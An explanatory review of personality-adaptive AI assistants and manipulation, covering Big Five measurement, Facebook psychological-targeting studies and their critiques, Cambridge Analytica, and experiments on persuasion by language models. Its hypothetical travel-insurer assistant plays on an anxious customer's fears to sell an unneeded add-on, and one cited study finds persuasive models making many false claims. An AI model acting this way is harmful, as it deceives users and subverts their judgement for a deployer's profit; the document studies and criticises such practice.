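# Personality-adaptive AI assistants and the manipulation of individual users

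## Personality-adaptive assistants and what counts as manipulation

A personality-adaptive assistant is an AI assistant that changes its behavior according to an estimate of its user's personality. It might be chatty with one customer and brief with another, or give two people different reasons for the same purchase. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of chatbot personality by Hasibur Rahman and Smit Desai, cites early work by Nass and Lee, who found in one experiment that extroverted users preferred an extroverted computer voice. Researchers in that tradition mostly wrote their systems' lines in advance, which kept the number of personalities small. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, needs only a written instruction to change its manner, so a company can now offer every user an assistant with a different manner.

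An assistant's deployer is the company or person, such as an insurer or a shop, that offers it to users and sets its instructions and goals. Deployers have an innocent reason to adapt an assistant's manner to each user, since people may prefer a manner that suits them, but they also have things to sell. It is an open question whether this adaptation gives deployers more power over what users choose. A separate question is when using that power wrongs users.

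### The Big Five

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which Edward Diener and Richard Lucas (2026) list in *Personality Traits*, a Noba textbook chapter. Openness is an appetite for new ideas, art and experiences. Conscientious people are careful, punctual and hard-working, extraverted people are talkative and enjoy company, and agreeable people readily go along with others. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel worry, anger and sadness often. A high neuroticism score is not a diagnosis. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, renamed the trait "Negative Emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds clinical in everyday English.

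The five traits come from the words people use to describe each other. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 of these words from a dictionary, on the theory that any important difference between people would have a word for it. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups descriptions that tend to go together. The most widely accepted result has five groups, one for each trait. A person's score on one trait is a poor predictor of their scores on the others, so a profile needs all five.

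Researchers mostly get those numbers by asking people about themselves. Donnellan, Oswald, Baird and colleagues introduced a very short questionnaire, the Mini-IPIP, in *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006). It has 20 statements, four for each trait, and the respondent rates each from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The neuroticism statements are "Have frequent mood swings", "Get upset easily", "Am relaxed most of the time" and "Seldom feel blue". Agreeing with the last two indicates low neuroticism, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. Someone who answers 4, 4, 2 and 3 therefore gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 on a scale from 4 to 20, which counts as high in the scoring guide that Noba prints. Some people agree with nearly anything, and Soto and John explain that this tendency cancels out when a scale has equal numbers of regular and reversed statements. The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills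 used an even shorter questionnaire, with 15 statements, in 29 countries (Rammstedt, 2025).

Scores from such short forms are fairly stable but not precise. The International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items, reports one-year correlations for a questionnaire closely related to the Mini-IPIP. People's scores a year apart correlate at .75 for extraversion, .69 for conscientiousness and neuroticism, and .62 for agreeableness, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. A deployer who treats a customer's score from last year as fixed will often be somewhat wrong.

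Traits are also matters of degree. "Introvert" and "extravert" name regions of one continuous scale, and most people score near the middle. One team reported four distinct personality types, but a commentary on their paper, *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, replies that the analysis cannot exclude a continuous spread. Software that acts on a trait still tends to divide the scale into categories. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a study of AI investment advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) sorted each trait into low, medium or high before turning it into instructions for their assistant. Two people with nearly identical scores can fall into different categories and get noticeably different assistants.

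Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that behaviour varies so much between situations that broad traits such as honesty might be an illusion. According to Noba, most psychologists have since settled on a middle position, that traits indicate how people act on average over many situations but are often poor guides to how they will act at a particular moment. This is some reason to expect personality matching to have modest effects on any single decision, such as one made in a chat with an insurer, although an assistant that somebody uses every day has many chances to influence them.

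### How an assistant adapts

To adapt to a user, the assistant first estimates their traits. It then chooses a framing for its arguments or a persona, meaning the character that comes across in its tone, warmth, confidence and choice of words. It writes replies to match and uses them to pursue a goal the deployer has set.

An assistant can estimate a user's personality from a questionnaire or from the conversation itself. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested a booking assistant on simulated customers. One version received a description of the customer's dominant trait, while another received only an instruction to adapt to whatever personality the dialogue revealed. Both could change how much detail and reassurance they gave and how they made recommendations. *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) sketches a design in which the software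 selects a role, such as coach, tutor or cheerleader, before every turn, based on the task, its urgency and the user's traits. It also sets how strongly the role's personality should show, for example by reducing extraversion to avoid tiring an introverted user with chatter.

Designs like this one specify an assistant's manner in much more detail than whose goal that manner serves. A deployer can easily add a goal through the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. In the investment study, Rahman and colleagues divided their system prompt into layers. One layer specified which recommendation to argue for and instructed the model to present it as its own judgement, while separate layers controlled the style and the use of personal details. Because manner and goal were set independently, a user who noticed the manner would have learned nothing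 about the goal.

In a hypothetical case, a travel insurer runs an adaptive assistant. A week before her flight, a policyholder opens the chat to ask whether her policy covers a missed connection. She asks twice what happens if the airline disputes the delay, and mentions that she has not been sleeping. The software estimates that she is high in neuroticism and switches to a protective, reassuring manner ("let's make sure nothing can spoil this for you"). It then recommends a $140 add-on because the insurer has instructed it to sell the add-on, even though her policy already covers most of the same things.

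The assistant in that chat could be adapting to her in two ways. Style matching changes how the assistant speaks but not what it recommends or the arguments it gives. Every customer would hear the same case for the add-on, put gently to her and briskly to someone calmer. Argument tailoring changes which reasons the assistant stresses and how it frames them, so she hears about hospital bills abroad while a bargain-hunter hears that the price goes up tomorrow. Rahman and colleagues call these style-based and context-based personalisation, respectively. They found that earlier researchers had rarely varied the two independently, and an experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell which one influenced people. Argument tailoring need not involve personality. Rahman and colleagues based theirs on age, occupation, income and personal values, among other things.

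Tone is harder to separate from factual claims in live conversation than in an experiment. Telling a user that "nothing can spoil this" sets a reassuring tone, but it also makes a claim about the product.

The insurer could instead give every customer the same protective voice. That persona might be very effective, but it would not be matched to each customer's personality. Similarly, if a warm assistant outsells a cold one among customers of every personality, that is evidence that warmth increases sales, but not that matching does. To show that matching matters, an experimenter has to compare people who got a persona that suits them with people who got an unsuitable or neutral one.

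### Liking, rating and deciding

The insurer might ask its customer whether she liked the assistant or found the message persuasive, or it might check whether she bought the add-on. Studies of personality matching use all three kinds of measure, and headlines about "more persuasive" AI often omit which one the researchers used.

How much people like or trust an AI system does not always match how much it influences them, and Rahman and colleagues collect several cases of this. Ruijten found that a dominant system persuaded people more although they liked it less, while matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of it but did not make it more persuasive. In a charitable-giving task, Genç and colleagues found that changing an AI's personality changed ratings of its trustworthiness and competence, but not donations. In other studies, people came to rely on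 an AI more while their trust in it stayed the same. How much people like an assistant is therefore weak evidence of whether it changes their decisions.

A rating of persuasiveness doesn't show that a message changed what the rater thinks or does. A person who calls an advertisement convincing is judging the advertisement, perhaps by how it would affect other people, and may then do exactly what she would have done anyway. Even a person whose opinion does change may not act on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, recorded beliefs on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation, then separately asked participants to commit in principle and to commit money.

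Standard ways to report such results include percentage-point differences and odds ratios. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 35.0% of participants changed their ranking of three stocks when the assistant's arguments were untailored and 59.2% did when they were tailored, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. Here it is 71/49 divided by 42/78, or about 2.7. (The published figure is 2.76, from a model that also takes style into account.) People who received tailored arguments were 1.7 times as likely to change their ranking, not 2.7 times, so reading the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities would exaggerate the effect.

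A standardised effect size, often written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers use it to compare results from different scales. Participants who got tailored arguments rated the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7 on average, against 4.46 for the rest. The spread was about 1.8, so *d* was 0.41. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The two groups' ratings still overlap heavily, and if they follow a bell curve, about a third of the participants who got tailored arguments gave a rating below the other group's average.

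*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides.

### Where manipulation begins

A large effect on decisions would not by itself prove wrongdoing, since good advice changes decisions too. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or not. A working definition of manipulation is influence that succeeds by evading or exploiting a person's judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, gives nearly the same definition. Akbulut and colleagues also treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, in contrast to rational persuasion,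 which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Simon, however, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation.

The disagreement is about what manipulation is, not just which words to use. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reports that philosophers have variously explained it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and that some doubt any single definition will do. The working definition fits some familiar cases badly. Nagging, for instance, is quite open and does not obviously evade anyone's judgement.

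The term "manipulation" fits the travel insurer's case reasonably well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, including fixing someone's attention on a feared aspect of an option and heightening the fear. Suppose the insurer's assistant dwells on foreign hospitals until the customer feels reckless going without the add-on, and never mentions how much her policy already covers. It need not say anything false. She buys the add-on because she is worried, and she probably wouldn't have bought it if the assistant had plainly explained her cover. If she declines anyway, she keeps her $140, but on the view of Akbulut and colleagues the attempt is still a harm, because it aims to subvert her ability to decide for herself.

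The insurer could keep the software, the estimate of her neuroticism and the protective voice, but change the goal to helping customers understand the cover they have. The assistant would then tell her that her policy pays for missed connections, show her the clause, explain which documents to ask the airline for if there is a dispute, and add that she has little reason to buy more. The gentle manner may well help, since a worried person can find a patient, orderly explanation easier to take in. Few people would call this manipulation, although the insurer has profiled her just as closely.

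Many real deployments will probably fall between these versions. Suppose she is going skiing, her policy excludes skiing injuries, and the add-on covers them. The assistant accurately tells her this and the price, in the voice it chose because she is anxious, and the insurer profits from the sale. A defender would call that good service, but a critic would answer that the voice sounds like someone on her side, and that she would have read the terms more carefully if it had sounded like a salesman.

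## Facebook advertisements matched to extraversion and openness

The experiments that made personality matching famous used advertisements, not assistants. Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012), in *Personalized Persuasion*, wrote five advertisements for one cell phone, each aimed at a different Big Five trait, and had 324 people evaluate them. Respondents rated an advertisement more highly the more closely it matched their own personality. Since the phone was always the same, the framing must have made the difference, which makes this an early case of argument tailoring. Hirsh explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles* that the team was interested in traits that cut across demographic groups, which a marketer who knows only a customer's age and sex would miss. The study measured how people rated the advertisements,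 not whether they bought the phone.

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether matching advertisements to personality also works on people who are just browsing Facebook. Their three campaigns reached about 3.7 million people, and they measured clicks, purchases and app installs instead of ratings. They reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when the advertisement fitted the audience.

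### How a Like stood in for a trait

Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had liked but not by how introverted they were, so Matz and colleagues needed to know which pages introverts like. They used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave its users real personality questionnaires between 2007 and 2012. Many users also let the app see their profiles, so the researchers could average the extraversion scores of the users who had liked a given page, such as Lady Gaga's. For the first campaign, they kept only pages that at least 400 of these users had liked, and whose likers were close to average on the other four traits. They then chose the pages with the highest and lowest average extraversion scores, such as "Making People Laugh" for extraverts and "Stargate" for introverts.

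Targeting people by their Likes is imprecise. The pages chosen to reach introverts had an average extraversion score only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), while those chosen to reach extraverts averaged 0.54 above it. Facebook's tool at the time also couldn't require two Likes at once, so a single Like was enough to put someone in an audience. Matz and colleagues argue that fuller profiles would have produced larger effects, which seems right if personality drove the results.

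The method was cheap, and the researchers collected no data about any individual, but it could still expose people's personalities. If a company shows a link only to people who like a page associated with introversion, anyone who follows the link unknowingly reveals to the company that they are probably introverted. Matz and colleagues point this out and add that none of the privacy measures then in force or under discussion addressed it.

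### Three campaigns, counted per 10,000 people

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and 38 judges confirmed that the two sets came across differently. Both sets ran for a week with extraverted and introverted women, so about half of the women saw advertisements meant for their own type and the rest saw the other set. The campaign reached 3,129,993 people and produced 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases.

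Of the 1,576,505 people who saw a matched advertisement, 238 bought something, or 1.51 per 10,000. Of the 1,553,488 who saw a mismatched one, 152 did, or 0.98 per 10,000. That is a relative gain of 54% and an absolute gain of about half a purchase per 10,000 people. To get one more sale, the retailer had to replace a mismatched advertisement with a matched one for roughly 19,000 people. The same arithmetic for all three campaigns gives these results:

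| Campaign and outcome | Matched, per 10,000 reached | Comparison, per 10,000 reached | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 1.51 | 0.98 (mismatched) | 0.53 | 54% |
| Crossword app, installs | 66.1 | 50.7 (mismatched) | 15.4 | 30% |
| Bubble-shooter game, installs | 37.4 | 32.4 (company's standard text) | 5.0 | 15% |

A tiny absolute gain can still be worthwhile. Going by the published costs, the beauty retailer paid about £8 per sale with matched advertisements and nearly £13 with mismatched ones. The whole campaign cost about £3,800.

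Matched and mismatched advertisements in this campaign both drew 33 clicks per 10,000 people, so the entire difference in sales arose afterwards, on the retailer's website. Visitors who came through the matched advertisements seem to have been more likely to buy. This is surprising, because one would expect a more appealing advertisement to bring in more visitors.

The crossword campaign ran for twelve days in the United States and matched advertisements to openness. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installs. Matching increased installs on average, but the gain came from people low in openness. Among them, 95.6 per 10,000 installed the app after seeing the traditional advertisement designed for them, against 41.5 after the imaginative one. Among people high in openness, the traditional advertisement also did slightly better, 53.7 against 47.8, although that gap could easily be chance.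 On these figures, showing everyone the traditional advertisement would have worked at least as well as matching.

For the bubble-shooter game, Matz and colleagues used one of the company's existing audiences, people connected with similar games, and found that it leaned introverted. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now!" The text tailored to introverts read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The tailored text got more installs among the 534,250 people reached, but the campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so that text may simply have been a better advertisement. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

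The base rates in the table come from people glancing at a feed or an app. Someone who has opened a chat with her insurer is far more likely to buy something. Suppose 10% of such customers would buy an add-on from a mismatched assistant. At the beauty campaign's odds ratio of 1.54, a matched assistant would raise that to 14.6%, a gain large enough to matter to any insurer. The Facebook campaigns give no particular reason to think the ratio would be the same in a chat, but their absolute gains may have been small more because of Facebook advertising than because of matching.

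### Who saw which advertisement

In a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the campaigns' results, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the comparison was not a randomised experiment. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's software chose which people within each audience saw the advertisements. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that each time the platform can show someone an advertisement, it holds an auction among the advertisers targeting that person. The result depends on their bids and on a prediction of how likely the person is to do what each advertiser wants, such as click or buy.

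Facebook will make different predictions for a quiet and a loud advertisement from the same retailer, so it may show them to different women, even among women who all liked "Stargate". If the women who saw the quiet one were already more likely to buy, it would sell more regardless of its wording. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, imagine a landscaping company that tests an advertisement about sustainability against one about beauty. The platform may show the sustainability advertisement to people who like the outdoors and the beauty advertisement to people who like home decor. If one performs better, the company can't tell whether the content or the audience made the difference.

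In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues conceded that ad-delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but thought them unlikely to explain these results. The pattern of sales in the beauty campaign gives that reply some support. Introverts bought more after the quiet advertisements and extraverts bought more after the loud ones. To produce this pattern, Facebook would have had to favour the quiet advertisements when choosing the better customers among introverts, and the loud ones when choosing among extraverts. The effect also held after a statistical control for age.

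However, delivery software is designed to find the people who will respond to a particular advertisement, so a bias that differs between audiences is plausible. Age is also a small part of the data the software has about users. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests on Meta's platforms in which Meta had at least randomized which advertisement each user was eligible to see. They compared the people who saw each advertisement, mostly by the numerical profile Meta uses to rank advertisements. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, where divergent delivery cannot arise, only 0.16% of comparisons differed that much. Gordon, who signed the 2018 letter, wrote this study with four co-authors who work for Meta at least part-time.

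Facebook may have delivered the crossword campaign's advertisements unevenly. In the audience low in openness, the traditional advertisement reached 18,210 people and the imaginative one reached 8,926.

Experimenters can reduce the imbalance by giving both advertisements identical settings for objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria. They found 17 more by searching a two-year period and ran a test of their own, again finding no imbalance.

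The Facebook campaigns are still useful evidence about advertising on Facebook. A company that wrote advertisements for introverts and extraverts, aimed them using Likes and left the rest to the platform did better than if it had swapped the audiences. Braun and Schwartz consider platform tests suitable for predicting how an advertisement will do on the same platform under the same conditions, but warn against using them as evidence of how its content affects people. The effect of content is what matters for an assistant. An insurer's chatbot talks to whoever opens the chat, and no auction selects the customers who will like its manner, so the insurer would not get any part of the 54% that came from delivery.

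### The average over 702 experiments

Experiments that randomly assign people to messages avoid the delivery problem, and psychologists have run hundreds of them. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 such experiments, with 206,482 participants. The messages were matched to people's goals, values, needs and other motives, so only some of the experiments concerned personality. The average correlation between getting a matched message and being persuaded was .20, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.40 or an odds ratio of 2.08. For messages matched to the person rather than to the situation or the product, the average was .17. Earlier meta-analyses of messages matched to characteristics such as age or beliefs about health had mostly found .10 or less.

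Effects vary widely around the average. A prediction interval gives the range where a new study's true effect should fall 95% of the time, and most of the intervals here ran from –.20 or lower to above .50. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about half of effects to be at least .20, but about one in ten to be –.20 or lower, where the matched message persuades people noticeably less than the alternative.

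The advantage of matched messages also depends a lot on what they are compared with. They beat messages that clashed with people's motives by .30 on average, but beat generic messages by only .17. Generic messages are harder to beat because their writers usually design them to appeal to most people. They are also the more realistic comparison, since a company is unlikely to show introverts an advertisement for extraverts on purpose. Among the Facebook campaigns, the one for the bubble-shooter game had the smallest relative gain, 15%, and was the only campaign that used the company's standard text as the comparison.

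Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, could have inflated these averages. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues compared journal articles with unpublished dissertations and found no overall difference. Of their 152 tests for various kinds of bias, 32 were statistically significant, with 18 suggesting that effects were too large and 14 that they were too small. However, many of the studies test for an interaction, meaning that the better message depends on who is reading. A large share of those results fell just on the significant side of the usual threshold, as one would expect if researchers reported their analyses selectively. Matz and colleagues also relied on an interaction in their beauty and crossword campaigns, but their results were well clear of the threshold.

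Students made up the samples in 64% of the studies. Effects were larger when messages were short, when people saw them only once, and when researchers measured the effects soon afterwards. These findings give little reason to expect that a deployer could use an assistant to influence someone over months of daily conversation, though few of the experiments resembled that situation.

### Why a match might work, and why it can backfire

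Psychologists have proposed several reasons why matching might persuade people. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026), a message that fits a person's enduring traits can seem more relevant and lead her to relate it to herself. A message in familiar terms is also easier to follow, and the reader may take that ease as a sign that the message is right. People may also pay closer attention to a message that seems to be about them, and so give its arguments more weight.

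These explanations have different implications for whether matching is manipulative. A reader who agrees because the message was easy to take in has not judged the case on its merits. If the match instead makes her examine the arguments more closely, it looks more like ordinary good communication. Sales figures like those from the Facebook campaigns can't show which of these happened.

Matching can also backfire when it makes people pay closer attention, because they may notice weak arguments. If a reassuring manner gets the travel insurer's customer to read the terms of the add-on carefully, she may discover that her policy already covers most of what it offers. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* that most researchers have concluded that matching helps persuasion, but also describe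 cases in which it made a message less persuasive.

A deployer can also misjudge a user's personality. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues describe liberals and conservatives who became markedly less likely to comply when a message used the other side's themes. Part of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore come from avoiding such clashes, which a generic message could do without a personality profile. Even a correct profile may be of little use if the trait means little to the person. Briñol, Burton and colleagues, in *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits*, report that matching works better on traits that people are confident they have, and a score inferred from a Like does not measure that confidence.

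### Cambridge Analytica

Much of personality targeting's notoriety comes from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018 after investigations in several countries. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe how its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm's supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. In 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, gave the *Guardian* an inside account. According to the newspaper's article, as summarised in *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?*, the firm took data from Facebook and built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans. The scandal also drew attention to David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski, the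 Cambridge University researchers behind myPersonality, who were among the co-authors of the 2017 Facebook study.

It is unclear whether the profiles changed anyone's vote, because nobody has published a controlled comparison between voters who received the firm's personality-matched messages and similar voters who received other messages or none. Nix was selling a service when he described its success, and Wylie's account concerns what the firm built and intended. A British parliamentary committee called targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices "more invasive than obviously false information", but it was judging the practice, not measuring its effect. Matz and colleagues mention press reports that one of the 2016 presidential campaigns had used psychological profiles to keep some Americans from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

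## Messages and political conversations tailored by language models

The Facebook campaigns relied on designers for every advertisement, so the researchers could afford one set for introverts and another for extraverts, but not a different message for each customer. A language model can write individual messages at almost no cost. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the messages more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that some scholars stress the power of AI tailoring, and therefore its danger, while others find small effects, effects in some contexts only, or none. Many of the results that favor tailoring come from studies in which people rated short written messages, while the less favorable results come mostly from political experiments, some of them very large.

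### Letting the model write the advertisement

Sandra Matz, who had led the Facebook study, and her colleagues ran some of the first tests in 2024, a set of seven small experiments that *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* cites as encouraging evidence. They used one-sentence prompts to have GPT-3 write one iPhone advertisement for an enthusiastic extravert, another for someone quiet and reserved, and similar pairs for other traits. Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire and marked on an 11-point scale which advertisement in each pair was more effective.

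Open, conscientious and extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisements tailored to them, but agreeable people did not. When the product was Nike trainers, the effect held only for openness and extraversion. The team left out neuroticism because a message written for emotionally stable people tends to appeal to everyone. The travel insurer in the earlier example matched its assistant to neuroticism, so these experiments did not test its approach.

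Later experiments in the series also asked how much people would pay. When participants saw the advertisements one after another, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. In a stricter experiment, where each person saw only one version, participants still rated matched advertisements higher, but the difference in stated prices was small enough to be chance. For the last experiment, ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each participant's most extreme trait, based on questionnaires from six to nine months earlier. People said they would pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome after seeing the tailored advertisement than after a generic one, and about $5 more for trainers, though the $5 difference could be chance. All these prices were answers to a survey question, and nobody actually paid them.

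At most 1,491 different people took part in the series. The usual total of 1,788 adds up the participants in each experiment, but the last experiment recruited its 297 people from the earlier ones.

One of the experiments also tested disclosure by dividing 471 people into three groups. One group learned nothing about where the advertisements came from, another learned that GPT-3 had written them, and the third learned that GPT-3 had written them for different personalities. Matching advertisements to personality worked about equally well in all three. This suggests that labels may offer little protection, but groups of about 157 are too small to rule out a moderate weakening of the effect. Even the fullest disclosure told people only that the advertisements were tailored, not which of their own traits an advertisement was aimed at.

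Simchon and colleagues did similar work on political advertisements in the same year, with openness as the trait. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* reports that ChatGPT's advertisements were significantly more persuasive when they suited a recipient's level of openness than when they clashed with it. However, a clashing advertisement is a weaker baseline than a generic one.

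### When the style crowds out the product

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, by Shuang Xu, Zili Zhou and Nan Zhao, reports less success at first. Its three experiments, run in China, had 189, 219 and 210 participants. In the first, GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages promoting a smartwatch and a flu vaccine, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Matching the message to the person worked for the vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness, with a *d* of around 0.7. It failed for the vaccine messages tailored to openness and for the smartwatch messages tailored to either trait.

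When the researchers reread the messages, they found that some focused too little on the product. The smartwatch text for down-to-earth readers promised quick access to health data, calls and payments. The text for open, artistic readers called the watch "a timepiece of art" and barely mentioned what it did. Xu and colleagues think the model treats an adjective like "artistic" as a cue for a style and fills in the phrases that usually go with it, rather than basing the message on what an artistic person might want from a watch. The people who wrote the five cell phone advertisements for Hirsh's team in 2012 had started with what people of a given personality might want from a phone.

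In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues used a prompt that listed the features both versions had to mention, a method they call semantic anchoring. For the watch, these features were health monitoring, answering calls and mobile payment. Matching now worked in nearly every test, and the significant effects ranged from *d* = 0.32 to 0.45. The third experiment covered five new topics and two more traits, and matching worked in 16 of 18 tests.

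That is decent evidence that matching can work when the content is controlled, but weaker evidence that anchoring was the reason. Xu and colleagues recruited a new sample for each experiment and never randomly assigned people to anchored or free messages. The one combination that had worked without anchoring was also weaker with it, falling from at least 0.64 to at most 0.45. Perhaps the free version had given conscientious readers better reasons to get vaccinated as well as a more congenial tone.

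Anchoring moves the messages towards style matching, since both versions cover the same features, but the versions still give different reasons. The anchored vaccine message for conscientious readers is about protecting other people's health, and the one for careless readers is about how a quick shot saves trouble later. All the outcomes were also ratings, including how likely people said they were to act, and the participants were mostly graduates in their twenties.

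The experiments also found that almost everyone preferred the same framing for some topics. Participants favoured the extraverted version of a message about a music festival, the agreeable version of an appeal for disaster relief and the open version of an advertisement for a photography workshop. For blind boxes, which are sealed packets of collectable toys, they slightly favoured the careless version. Xu and colleagues call these preferences topic stereotypes. The festival preference had a *d* of 0.65 to 0.74, while the largest matching effect in the same experiment was 0.68. Even the more introverted half of the sample therefore probably leaned towards the extraverted version, and a promoter would do well to send it to everyone. Similarly, in the Facebook crossword campaign, the traditional advertisement did at least as well as the alternative with both audiences.

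### Ten cents and the wrong profile

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured what people did with real money. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each received a ten-cent bonus that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each participant read six appeals in the form of social media posts, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant and one to somebody else.

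The profiles covered age, gender, politics and religiosity, but not personality traits. The researchers made the false profile as different as possible from the person's real one, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, a tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely tailored one. The gain over the generic post was about a quarter of a cent (*d* = 0.12). Because all six posts drew on the same bonus, a charity could gain at the expense of the others without anyone giving more overall. Tailoring might therefore do less for a charity that wants to increase total giving.

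Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. Yet across human and GPT-4.5 authors combined, tailored posts got more money than generic ones. Usually, ratings change but behaviour doesn't. The experiment reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first experiment, and only the human authors were new. They were laypeople writing for readers like themselves, with a $10 prize for the ten best posts. These new authors may have produced the extra gain, although a statistical test found no clear difference between human and machine authors in how much tailoring helped.

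A wrong profile hurt the model's posts more than the human ones. Readers rated GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts 4.55, well below its generic posts, but rated the three kinds of human post about the same. The most likely explanation is that the model follows a profile more conspicuously than people do. This is a risk for deployers who have to guess their users' characteristics, since in these ratings a wrong profile lowered the model's score by 0.4 points and a correct one didn't raise it. Most wrong guesses would be closer to the truth than the opposite profiles used in the experiment, though, so they should do less harm to the ratings.

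### How much tailoring adds to a conversation

Unlike a post, a chatbot can reply to the person it is trying to persuade. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 positions on public issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study had 42,357 different participants, though reports often give the sample as 76,977 because many people took part more than once.

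Some of the models, chosen at random, received information about the user in advance. The simplest method put the user's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, into the prompt. A second method trained models on past conversations that included such details. A third used the details in a reward model, which scored possible replies and chose the one most likely to persuade that user. Averaged over all three methods, the information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. No method in any of the studies added more than one point.

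The same experiments measured other ways of making a model more persuasive, including post-training, which is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| What the researchers changed | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the user, average of all methods | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 8.3 |
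| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of developers' own chat models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computation in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

A developer's ordinary updates could matter more than any of these. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

The successful changes all led the models to give more information. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, giving the model a file on the user added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to give facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

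Many of the facts the models gave to persuade people were wrong. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make things up became less accurate and no more persuasive. Still, a model with no profile of a user could change her mind and leave her with several false beliefs.

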